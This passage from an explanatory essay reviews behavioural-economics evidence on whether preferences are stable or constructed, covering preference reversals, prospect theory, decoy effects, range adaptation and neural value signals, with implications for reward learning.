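To get from these results to the strong form of Slovic's claim, we need five premises:

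- People's answers change with the wording, the method or an irrelevant number.
- Random error does not explain the changes.
- The options and the information stay the same.
- If people had stable values, their answers would agree.
- What holds for bets and noises also holds for most of what people care about.

There is very good evidence from preference reversals and framing that people's answers change with how the question is asked, and mixed evidence from arbitrary prices. Random error explains little of the change, because answers mostly shift in the direction the researchers predicted. Errors that lean in one direction could still account for part of the reversals, but a model in which dollar prizes reliably inflate dollar prices implies that the method of asking matters. The options and the information clearly stay the same in the experiments with bets, but this is less clear in the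 disease problem.

The weakest premise is that stable values would produce matching answers, because two ways of measuring the same value can disagree, just as two thermometers can in the same room. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's results give this objection some support. In 90% of the reversals, people's choices among the two bets and the sum of money fitted a single ranking, and only their prices conflicted with it. A defender of latent utility can therefore hold that choices reveal the ranking and that pricing measures it badly.

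The problem with this reply is that choice isn't a neutral way to measure preferences either. In the road safety problem, people gave casualties far more weight when choosing than they did under the fill-in method, and the data don't show which weight was right. Slovic and his colleagues were careful not to treat choices as the true preference. We can check a thermometer against an independent measure of temperature, but we can check an answer about preferences only against other answers. Which answer should count when judging a person's welfare is a separate question.

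If the strong form were true and people had no stable preferences, it would be surprising that nearly everyone valued the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their digits. People in that experiment had a ranking of similar products but no fixed rate of exchange between products and dollars. The road safety problem likewise suggests that people have no settled rate of exchange between casualties and money, although nobody doubts that they want fewer casualties and more money.

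Slovic's examples of constructed preferences are mostly difficult trade-offs, and he did not claim that all preferences are constructed. The strong form of the claim is most plausible for such trade-offs and for the prices of things people rarely buy. In one experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Attitudes to risk also vary with how they are measured. These findings give us no reason to think that someone who likes tea and hates coffee would come to prefer coffee if the question were worded differently.

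### Plott's alternative: preferences people have to discover

Plott drew a different lesson from the reversals he had failed to remove. His discovered preference hypothesis has three stages. At first, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task. With practice, feedback and incentives, their choices come to reflect what they want. Finally, they also take account of how other people will reason. If he is right, most laboratory experiments observe people in the first stage.

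John List tested whether trading experience reduces the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to become attached to things they have been given. At a market for sports cards and memorabilia, he gave each visitor one of two collectables of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should accept, since half would have received the one they liked less. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only 23% of other visitors did, which suggests that the other visitors had become attached to what they were given. List later encouraged randomly selected people to trade more and found that the effect shrank among them too, so the difference is probably not just due to people who swap easily being more likely to become dealers.

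Training can also help. People usually demand more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy one. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that this gap disappeared when they explained the pricing procedure thoroughly and let participants practise with lotteries. But when Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011, the same training removed the gap for mugs and left a large one for lotteries, even though participants had practised with them. Plott's hypothesis would need to explain why the practice didn't help there. Expertise doesn't always help with framing either. McNeil and colleagues found in 1982 that reading about survival rates rather than death rates influenced doctors much as it did patients.

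Preference reversals became less common with experience in some markets. In a 1990 experiment, Chu and Chu took money from participants by exploiting their inconsistent preferences, and the reversals soon disappeared. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) compared market and non-market tasks with repetition, feedback and incentives. Slovic counts it among the experiments that eliminated reversals, while Collins and James (2015) say only that it reduced them.

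People's valuations may become more consistent with practice because they discover their preferences, or because they adjust to the prices they see. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested this in 2003 with repeated auctions and found that people moved their bids towards earlier market prices. A bidder who already knew what a lottery was worth to her would have had no reason to adjust her bid this way. Ariely and colleagues found a similar effect when participants bid against each other for payment to listen to unpleasant noises. Prices converged within each group, but groups that had started with a high number continued to demand more than those that had started with a low one.

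Letting people practise before asking them again would therefore not show a reward learner whether they had discovered a preference or acquired one during the practice. To find out, it would have to start different people from different points and check whether they reached the same preference.

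## Risky choice: preferences, heuristics or errors from limited information

Practice reduced the gap between buying and selling prices least for lotteries, where the gap was still large after training. People's choices between lotteries also depart from expected utility in regular ways, and economists disagree about whether these departures reflect what people want or how they cope with a difficult problem.

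One such departure violates the independence axiom. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most managers (68%) took the sure $25,000. The second problem was identical, except that both options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. This removes the same $25,000 payment from both options, so independence requires the same choice in both problems. But 77% chose the riskier option in the second problem, and 53% switched from the safe option to the risky one.

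### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain results like these, and revised it in 1992. Its two main changes to expected utility are that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and multiply each value by a decision weight instead of a probability.

The 1992 version gives a gain or loss of x the value

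v(x) = x^a if x ≥ 0, and −λ(−x)^a if x < 0.

An exponent a below 1 makes each extra dollar matter less, for losses as well as gains. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. A chance p of a single prize gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Here γ controls how probabilities are weighted and is unrelated to the discount factor. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If it is somewhat lower, small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters separately for each of 25 graduate students. The median a was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

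Suppose a gamble offers a 5% chance of winning $100. With γ = 0.61, p^γ is 0.161 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.969. Their sum is 1.130, which raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.222. The weight is therefore 0.161/1.222, or about 0.13, more than twice the true probability. The value of the prize is 100^0.88, or 57.5, so the gamble is worth 0.13 × 57.5, or about 7.6. A sure $10 is also worth about 7.6, although the gamble pays only $5 on average.

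The same calculation for three other gambles gives what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. People take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely.

| Gamble | Average result | Sure amount the formula treats as equal | Students' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
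| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

When a gamble has several prizes, weighting each one separately can make a worse gamble seem better. A 5% chance of $100 plus a 5% chance of $99 would get a total weight of 0.26, while a 10% chance of $100, which is plainly better, would get only 0.19. The 1992 version avoids this by working down from the best prize. The $100 gets w(0.05), and the $99 gets the extra weight from raising the chance of a prize from 5% to 10%, which is w(0.10) − w(0.05), or 0.05. It weights losses the same way, starting from the worst.

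The students wanted a median prize of $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100. With the median parameters, the formula predicts about $274. Each parameter is the median of its own set of estimates, so together they may not describe any one student.

The students chose between each gamble and a series of sure amounts, over three sessions. All four parts of the pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. But the correlation between their valuations of the same gamble in different sessions averaged only 0.55, so even these careful measurements contain a lot of noise.

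### How well the pattern holds up

In 2020, an international team repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated 94% of the results, though 77% of the effects they measured within countries were smaller than the originals. The weakest finding was the reversal of risk attitudes between gains and losses, which appeared in 73% of the comparisons across countries. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, but expected utility could also account for about half of those.

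Estimates of loss aversion vary more. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Two earlier meta-analyses, cited by Healthcare Economist (2024), found lower values. One put λ at 1.31 using 17 studies of financial lotteries, and the other put it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, using 33 studies of brand choice. Individuals also differ, and in student samples about a quarter of people give gains more weight than losses.

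Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, examined the rest of prospect theory using 812 estimates from 166 papers. They found the expected insensitivity to probability almost everywhere, but its strength varied widely, and study characteristics explained only 21.5% of that variation. The best predictor was the method of measurement, with people seeming less sensitive to probability when they filled in a list of choices than when they made one choice at a time. Studies that used different methods often differed in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the method caused the difference. But prospect theory gives no reason to expect the method to affect the estimates, and preference reversals show that how people are asked can matter.

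### Rules that ignore most of the information

A person's choices can fit prospect theory even if she isn't calculating anything like it. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone who needs $50 might consider bets one at a time and take the first that seems likely enough to win her that much. Her choice shows that this bet met her standard and the earlier ones didn't. A reward-learning algorithm that assumed she had compared all the bets would wrongly infer that she preferred this one to bets she never looked at.

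The priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006, is a more precise rule for choosing between gambles. For gains, it has three steps:

- Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
- Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
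- Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

This rule never multiplies a prize by its probability, but it predicts both the fourfold pattern and the cycle in Tversky's 1969 experiment. The smallest prize in every gamble was zero, and the chances of winning differed by only about four percentage points between neighbouring gambles, so the rule selects the gamble with the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the chances differed by about 17 points, so the rule selects the gamble with the better chance. Someone who follows this rule has no utility function for gambles, though she may still want as much money as possible.

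The rule leads to bad choices when a gamble is slightly better on an early comparison but much worse on a later one. Offered a sure $15 or a 99% chance of $100, people following the rule would take the $15, because the smallest prizes differ by more than $10. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore limited it to difficult choices, where the gambles have similar average payoffs. But people would have to compare the averages, at least roughly, to know when the rule applies. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested the steps in 2008 by hiding the numbers until people moved a mouse over them. People moved between the prize and probability of the same gamble more often than the rule predicts, as if they were combining the two.

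### Noisy numbers and limited attention

People may instead try to maximise something simple, such as average winnings, but perceive the numbers imprecisely. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford developed this idea in a 2021 model of a choice between a sure amount C and a chance p of a larger amount X.

Suppose she perceives the logarithm of each amount with some random error. She also knows roughly which amounts are common, so her best estimate lies between what she perceived and a typical amount. If r is the perceived logarithm, the estimate takes the form k·exp(b·r), where b is less than 1 and falls as her perception gets noisier. She takes the gamble if p times her estimate of X exceeds her estimate of C. The factor k cancels, so in the absence of a bias towards either option she is equally likely to choose either one when

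X/C = (1/p)^(1/b).

With perfect perception, b is 1, and she values an even chance of $20 the same as a sure $10. If b is 0.8, the prize has to be about $23.80 to match the sure $10. She looks averse to risk, although an extra dollar is worth the same to her at every level of wealth. Pulling her estimates towards typical amounts is the best she can do with noisy perceptions, so her caution comes from dealing sensibly with limited information. Imai and colleagues describe later models that explain probability weighting in a similar way.

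In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how certain they were about their own decisions, and found that those who were less certain responded less to changes in the probabilities. In their account, when a person is unsure how to value a gamble, her answer falls between the one she would give after careful thought and some intermediate default. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* explains that participants in such experiments first have to confirm that the question about certainty is whether they made the best decision for themselves, not whether the lottery will pay.

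Suppose she gives 73% of the weight to the stated chance and 27% to a default of 36%. She then treats a 5% chance as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%, as prospect theory does with γ = 0.61. The two theories fit these choices equally well, but only the one with a default predicts that the bias will shrink when she becomes more certain. Imai and colleagues report an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which the insensitivity to probability disappeared when people saw sample draws from the gambles, even though the experimenters had already fully described the gambles and the draws added no information.

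In theories of rational inattention, people also decide how much information to take in. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if attention has a cost in proportion to the information gained, the best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

P(A) = P₀(A)·exp(u(A)/κ) / Σ P₀(B)·exp(u(B)/κ),

where the sum covers all options B. P₀(A) is how often she chooses A across all the problems of this kind that she expects to face, and κ is the cost of attention. This is a logit with an added habit, and it has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, with P₀ in place of the reference policy.

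Someone who takes the safe option in 80% of such problems might face a gamble that is better for her by exactly κ. The odds of safe to risky are then 0.8 to 0.2e, so she still takes the safe option about 60% of the time. Anyone fitting an ordinary logit to these choices would conclude that she prefers the safe option. She would have chosen better if she had studied the problem for longer, but by her own standards that wasn't worth the extra attention.

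### The same pattern without risk

If the fourfold pattern comes from people's risk preferences, it should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes containing money. One set had $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all the boxes, so the payment was always $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is therefore a mistake, whatever a person's risk preferences.

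The 184 people in the main experiment valued lotteries and mirrors in much the same way. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries on average, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People with a stronger pattern for lotteries usually had a stronger one for mirrors too (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed the pattern for lotteries alone. Oprea concludes that the pattern is largely a mistake people make when an option is hard to value, and that economists should not treat it as a preference when they judge what is good for people.

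Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and argued that many had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Careless answers could also produce the pattern, as the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) explains. Suppose 70% of people give the correct value for a mirror and 30% pick an amount between $0 and $25 at random. For a mirror worth $2.50, the average answer is 0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50, or $5.50. For one worth $22.50, it is $19.50. The average is too high for the low-value mirror and too low for the high-value one, as it would be if people were misweighting probabilities. The median is correct in both cases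 because most people give the correct value.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the critics removed people who had made errors and, at the same time, switched from averages to medians. Among people with no errors, average values for the mirrors still showed the pattern, and the correlation with lotteries remained strong. Oprea also notes that the comprehension questions corrected people as they went along, so an early error doesn't mean someone was still confused when the experiment began.

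Simonsohn (2025) defends the median in *“Complexity” 2*. In a second reply, Oprea accepts that the median can be a good statistic but argues that here it hides how lopsided the errors are, since about three quarters of them go in the direction prospect theory predicts. This doesn't rule out carelessness, because someone who picks at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue the $2.50 mirror nine times out of ten. The correlation between the two tasks is harder to dismiss, but careless or confused people might do badly on both.

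Both sides' results suggest that average valuations of lotteries contain a good deal of error, but the two sides disagree about whether it comes from a misunderstanding of this experiment or from a general difficulty with valuing lotteries. The typical participant who passed every check valued the mirrors correctly but still departed from expected value for the lotteries, so difficulty with averaging the boxes can't be the whole explanation for that participant. Another critic accepts Oprea's data but argues that the pattern can still describe choices under risk even if it also appears without risk. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the pattern is a preference.

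### Letting the data choose the theory

All these theories began with someone's idea about how people choose. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues instead collected choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles, many more than in earlier experiments, and trained neural networks to predict how often people would choose each gamble. Some networks had to follow expected utility or prospect theory but could learn any shape for the curves. Others could value each gamble in any way, but separately from the alternative. The least restricted networks could evaluate both gambles together.

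The curves that the networks learned looked much like those of prospect theory, but the networks that processed both gambles together predicted choices better. Peterson and colleagues also found a simpler model that did almost as well. It has two value functions and two weighting functions, and the features of the pair determine how much it uses each. In this model, a gamble's value therefore depends on what else is on offer. This counts against latent utility in its simple form, though people might instead have one set of values and switch between methods of estimating them.

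Later researchers used about a million decisions in 11,000 problems to study which problems cause errors. Problems were harder when one gamble was better in some respects and worse in others, which made their possible results hard to compare. This complexity explained more of the estimated errors than the closeness of the gambles' values did. It also made people seem more averse to risk than they were.

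In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues went beyond gambles by training a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. But a model that predicted every choice perfectly would predict mistakes as well as considered decisions, so we can't tell from predictive accuracy alone whether a choice was a mistake.

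### A taste or a mistake

Suppose a system has learned from a woman's choices that she values a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of winning $100 at $10, and it can buy her one for $8. The system should buy the ticket if the 0.13 weight is part of what she wants, perhaps because she enjoys hoping for the prize, but not if she misjudges small chances, because she would lose $3 per ticket on average.

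Loss aversion raises the same problem with more at stake. She refuses an even chance of winning $180 or losing $100, although the bet would gain her $40 on average. If losing $100 would hurt her more than winning $180 would please her, the system should refuse such offers too. If she refuses because she perceives the amounts imprecisely, a system that can calculate exactly should accept them. A reward-learning method that uses prospect theory to make a system share her attitudes to risk treats those attitudes as preferences, but a method that uses the theory only to interpret her choices can treat those attitudes as errors and correct for them.

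One way to test whether a risky choice is a mistake is to make the decision easier and see whether the person changes their mind. They could look at sample draws, see the average result, or say how certain they are of their choice. But these methods can disagree. In 2026, a group of economists compared three methods for identifying choices that people could improve. The methods picked out different choices and had conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk are legitimate. A system that corrected someone's choices would therefore need evidence that the person makes mistakes and a reason to trust one method over another.

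## Values that depend on the menu and on past rewards

In the simpler model of risky choice that Peterson and colleagues found, a gamble's value depends on what else is on offer. Marketing researchers have reported similar effects with everyday products since the 1980s. Other experiments show that an option's value can also depend on the alternatives a person previously saw it with, even when those are no longer available.

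### What a third option can do

Suppose printer A is fast and costs $300, and printer B is slower and costs $150. Out of 100 shoppers, 45 buy A and 55 buy B. The shop then adds printer D, which is slightly slower than A and costs $320. A dominates D, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. B does not dominate D, because D is faster. Hardly anyone buys D, but 55 shoppers now buy A and 43 buy B. This is the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy such as D makes the option that dominates it more popular.

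In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 that people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When the menu also included a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one.

In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mostly from the options it resembles. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with soft drinks. Half of consumers want a cola and half want a lemon-lime drink, and those who want a cola almost always choose Pepsi over Coke. Coke and 7-Up split the market equally until Pepsi arrives and takes nearly all of Coke's customers.

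| Effect | Shares with two options | Shares with three options | Does an old option's share rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | A 45%, B 55% | A 55%, B 43%, decoy 2% | Yes |
| Compromise | Cheap 50%, middle 50% | Cheap 22%, middle 57%, expensive 21% | Yes, in this experiment |
| Similarity | Coke 50%, 7-Up 50% | Coke 1%, 7-Up 50%, Pepsi 49% | No |

All three effects can change which of two options sells better, so each can make market shares violate menu independence. But shares can change in this way without anyone changing their mind. The cola drinkers, for example, rank Pepsi first, Coke second and 7-Up last whether or not Pepsi is available.

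A rise in an old option's share is harder to explain. Random utility with fixed utilities implies regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise another option's share. A shopper who ranks B above A has no reason to switch to A when D appears. The attraction effect therefore breaks regularity as well as menu independence. The compromise effect breaks regularity only when it is strong enough to raise the middle option's share. If the middle camera's share had fallen to 45% and the cheap one's to 30%, the middle camera would have overtaken the cheap one without gaining share.

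The compromise effect may also be reasonable, since someone who knows little about cameras could learn from the $470 model that $240 is not an extravagant price.

### How robust is the attraction effect?

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. They asked students to choose between imaginary products in six categories, including cars, restaurants and beers, and described each product with two attributes, such as price and quality. On average, adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it. This broke regularity and contradicted the usual assumption that a new product takes most of its customers from similar ones. By that assumption, the decoy should have taken the most share from the option that dominated it, because the two were similar.

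Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the attraction effect may be confined to products described entirely in numbers. In their studies, it usually disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room and only the price was a number. In *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2021), Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett found no attraction effect in choices between films.

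Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the early criticism in 2014. They argued that the effect appears only if people notice that one option dominates the decoy, and don't already have firm views about the trade-off. This is a reasonable defence, since it is easy to see that 35 pages a minute is worse than 40, and harder to see that one hotel room is worse than another in every respect. But it also means a decoy may have little effect on many everyday purchases, where features are hard to compare or people already know what they like.

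In *The Elusiveness of Context Effects in Decision Making* (2021), Mikhail Spektor, Sudeep Bhatia and Sebastian Gluth reviewed conflicting findings on context effects. They attribute many of the conflicts to differences in how the options are arranged on the screen, how concrete their attributes are, and how long people have to decide. The usual effects disappear under some conditions and reverse under others. This is a problem for both accounts of preference. Latent utility in its simple form predicts no context effects, while constructed preference has to predict when a decoy will help or hurt an option.

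### Learning values in pairs

The alternatives also matter when people learn from experience what an option pays. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, asked 60 people to choose repeatedly between abstract symbols presented in four fixed pairs. In one pair, each choice won either €1 or nothing, and in another, either 10 cents or nothing. The other two pairs involved losses of the same sizes. One symbol in each pair gave the better result 75% of the time, and the other 25%. Participants had to learn the outcomes and their odds by trial and error.

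In a final test, participants chose between every possible combination of two symbols, without seeing the results. The better symbol from the 10-cent pair paid 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol from the €1 pair paid 25 cents. But participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71% of the test choices where it appeared, and the 25-cent symbol in only 41%. They also chose the 7.5-cent symbol more often when the two were offered against each other. The better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair, which lost money on average, was likewise chosen more often than the worse symbol from the 10-cent winning pair.

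In a larger experiment from 2021, Bavard and colleagues tested 800 people with pairs of symbols worth up to 10 points or up to 1 point. One of the final choices was between a 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5 on average, and a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) and reported that participants chose the more valuable symbol 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

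### Range adaptation

Range adaptation is the idea that people judge each result by where it falls between the worst and the best results in its setting. The adapted reward is

(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min),

where r is the actual reward, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards in that setting. In the €1 pair, winning €1 counts as 1 and winning nothing counts as 0. In the 10-cent pair, winning 10 cents also counts as 1. The symbol that wins €1 a quarter of the time therefore has an adapted value of 0.25, and the one that wins 10 cents three quarters of the time has an adapted value of 0.75. In a pair where people can only lose, avoiding the loss counts as 1, which explains why a symbol that loses money on average can seem attractive.

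If people adapted completely, they would learn equally well in every pair, but they did somewhat better when €1 was at stake. The model that fitted best overall in the 2018 experiment therefore mixes the two kinds of value:

ω × adapted reward + (1 − ω) × actual reward.

With rewards in euros, the 25-cent symbol is worth 0.25 for any ω, because its adapted and actual values are the same. The 7.5-cent symbol is worth 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), which exceeds 0.25 when ω is above about 0.26. The average estimate of ω was 0.50, so the model predicts the reversal for a typical participant.

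Adapting in this way helps when the difference in pay is small. Participants with a higher ω more often chose the better symbol in the 10-cent pairs, but they did worse in the final test. The average ω was also higher in an experiment that sometimes showed what the other symbol would have paid (0.58) than in one that never did (0.34). The extra information helped people learn which symbol in a pair was better, but it also made them rely more on that comparison when the symbols later appeared in new pairs.

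### Rewarding oneself for choosing well

Molinaro and Collins propose a different explanation. People set themselves the goal of choosing the best available option and find it rewarding to succeed. In this model, someone learns from

ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × actual reward,

where the goal reward is 1 if she chose the best option available and 0 if she did not. For a pair with only two possible results, this works much like range adaptation, so they designed an experiment in which the two explanations make different predictions.

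Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol that paid about 14 points, a middle one that paid about 50 and a high one that paid about 86. Participants sometimes saw all three symbols from a set and sometimes only two. The middle symbol appeared in 20 pairs per set, always with the low symbol in the first set and always with the high symbol in the second.

If the range is calculated over all three symbols in a set, range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. But the first set's middle symbol was the best option in half of the rounds where it appeared, while the other middle symbol was never the best. When participants later chose between the two, they picked the first set's symbol 76% of the time. A second group of 55 people showed the same pattern.

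Range adaptation would make the same prediction as the goal model if participants treated each pair on the screen as a separate setting, with a range of 14 to 50 in one pair and 50 to 86 in the other. Molinaro and Collins tested this possibility with another 50 people by leaving the unavailable symbol and its result visible, and the preference remained. This makes it less likely that participants treated the pairs separately, though they may still have ignored the symbol they couldn't choose. In older data, the goal model did better with the 800 participants of 2021, but range adaptation did slightly better with the 60 from 2018.

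At least part of the effect in these experiments seems to come from mistaken beliefs about pay. When Molinaro and Collins asked participants to estimate what each symbol was worth on a scale from 0 to 100, the average estimates for the two middle symbols were about 56 and 39, although both had paid about 50. Someone with a fixed utility function for money could still choose the worse symbol because she misremembers what it paid, so the experiments don't establish that people want less money. But if succeeding is rewarding in itself, participants cared about more than money while they were learning.

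### Does the brain compute a common value?

Range adaptation and the goal model both assume that the brain stores a value for each option. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, make the stronger assumption that the brain converts options as different as food and money into amounts of a single value, called a common currency, and compares those amounts. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that this idea is appealing because consistent choices seem to require a single scale. But the shopper who always spends half her money on rice is consistent without comparing any values, so this argument alone does not establish that a common currency exists.

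The neural evidence comes largely from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and from areas connected with it. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the common currency but describes evidence that the same regions track how much people value money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons that respond to a smell associated with a particular juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, as we would expect if they tracked the juice's current value to the animal.

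Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not represent value at all. They start from the fact that economists infer an apple's value from a person's choices. A neuron that tracks the person's attention to the apple, or their readiness to reach for it, would also become more active as that value rises. A correlation between a neuron's activity and value is therefore weak evidence that the neuron encodes value.

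Hayden and Niv also point out that some reinforcement learning algorithms and models of choice do not compute values. For example, an algorithm can make an action more likely whenever it pays off, without storing an estimate of what the action is worth. The priority heuristic for choosing between gambles also works without values.

Defenders of the common currency can point to experiments that change brain activity, not just measure it. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites work in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex showed a causal link between its value signals and choices. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or switching off the region has had conflicting effects on choice. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect from switching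 off the middle part of the region. Several other regions carry similar signals, so one might compensate for the loss of another. Stimulation can show that a region influences choices, but it is harder to show that the region does so by comparing options on a single scale.

*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends the idea against critics who say that some actions bypass value and that different psychological systems don't share a currency. Even if this defence succeeds, the brain could put every option on one scale and still value the same option differently in different settings. This could happen if neurons that respond to value adjusted to their setting. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* describes how researchers are looking for such an adjustment, similar to the way neurons in the retina adjust to the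 surrounding light.

Knowing whether the brain has a common currency for value wouldn't tell us whether preferences are latent or constructed. A brain with a common currency could still work out each value on the spot from whatever is salient, as constructed preference suggests, and a brain without one could still produce choices that fit a fixed utility function. The answer matters more to mentalists, who need preferences to correspond to something in the mind or brain, than to behaviourists like Gul and Pesendorfer.

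### Adding the menu to the utility function

A defender of latent utility could accept that menus matter and write u(A, S) for the utility of option A on menu S. This gives up the simple form of the view, but it keeps the idea that people choose what has the most utility, with some random error. McFadden described a general version in the 1970s, now called the universal logit:

P(A from S) = exp(u(A, S)) / Σ exp(u(B, S)),

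where the sum runs over all the options B on the menu.

Without further limits, this formula can fit any observed shares. We can set each utility to the logarithm of the observed share, so printer A's utility is ln 0.45 without the decoy and ln 0.55 with it. The formula then returns exactly those shares. For the same reason, it predicts nothing about a menu that nobody has tried.

To make predictions, a model has to restrict how utility varies with the menu. Zhang and colleagues divide the utility of A into parts:

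u(A, S) = v(A) + an effect of each other option + an effect of each pair of other options + …

With 20 products, the complete version has more than 10 million terms, while a version restricted to the effects of single options has 400. The restricted version makes predictions that can be tested. For example, if one decoy multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by 1.5 and another doubles them, it predicts that the two together will triple them.

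DeepHalo is a neural network that lets researchers choose how many of these layers to include. Zhang and colleagues tested it on data about how people in the San Francisco area travelled to the shops, choosing from up to eight ways of travelling. Fairly simple menu effects were enough in this dataset. For trips outside the training data, the ordinary logit gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 18%, compared with 21% for a model with the effects of single options and 22% for DeepHalo. A version of DeepHalo limited to the effects of single options and pairs fitted the training data almost as well as the full one.

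These gains don't show that the menu changed anyone's preferences. A traveller whose menu doesn't include driving may have no car, and may have different tastes from someone with a car. Menu terms in a model can capture such differences between people. An experiment that assigns menus at random would avoid this problem.

Even with unlimited data, choices identify only differences in utility, as in the ordinary logit. Adding the decoy raises the odds of A over B from 45:55 to 55:43, and the model fits this change equally well whether A became more attractive or B became less attractive. A system therefore could not learn from the shopper's choices between the printers whether the decoy left her more satisfied with A.

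### A rule that can fail

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, propose a rule with much less freedom. It uses only how the options rank on each attribute and how much attention the person pays to that attribute. With two options, the better one on an attribute scores 2 and the other scores 1. With three, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. An option's share is

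Σ (attention × score) / (number of attributes × total of the scores for one attribute).

Suppose shoppers give speed an attention of 0.6 and price 0.9. Printer A is faster and B is cheaper, so A scores 2 on speed and 1 on price, while B scores 1 and 2. A's share is (0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)/(2 × 3) = 35%, and B's is 40%. The remaining 25% of shoppers buy nothing. When decoy D joins, A scores 3 on speed and 2 on price, while B scores 1 and 3. A's share is now (0.6 × 3 + 0.9 × 2)/(2 × 6) = 30%, and B's is 27.5%. The decoy has put A ahead of B, although shoppers give each attribute the same attention as before and A and B still rank in the same order on each.

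But A's share has fallen from 35% to 30%. Under this rule, a third option can never raise the share of either of the first two. On an attribute where A was the better of two, its part of the total score drops from 2/3 to at most 1/2, and where it was the worse, its part stays at 1/3 or falls. The rule can reproduce a reversal in the ranking but not the rise in share that Huber, Payne and Puto found. It also predicts that 17.5% of shoppers will buy the decoy, which seems far too many for a printer that is slower and more expensive than A.

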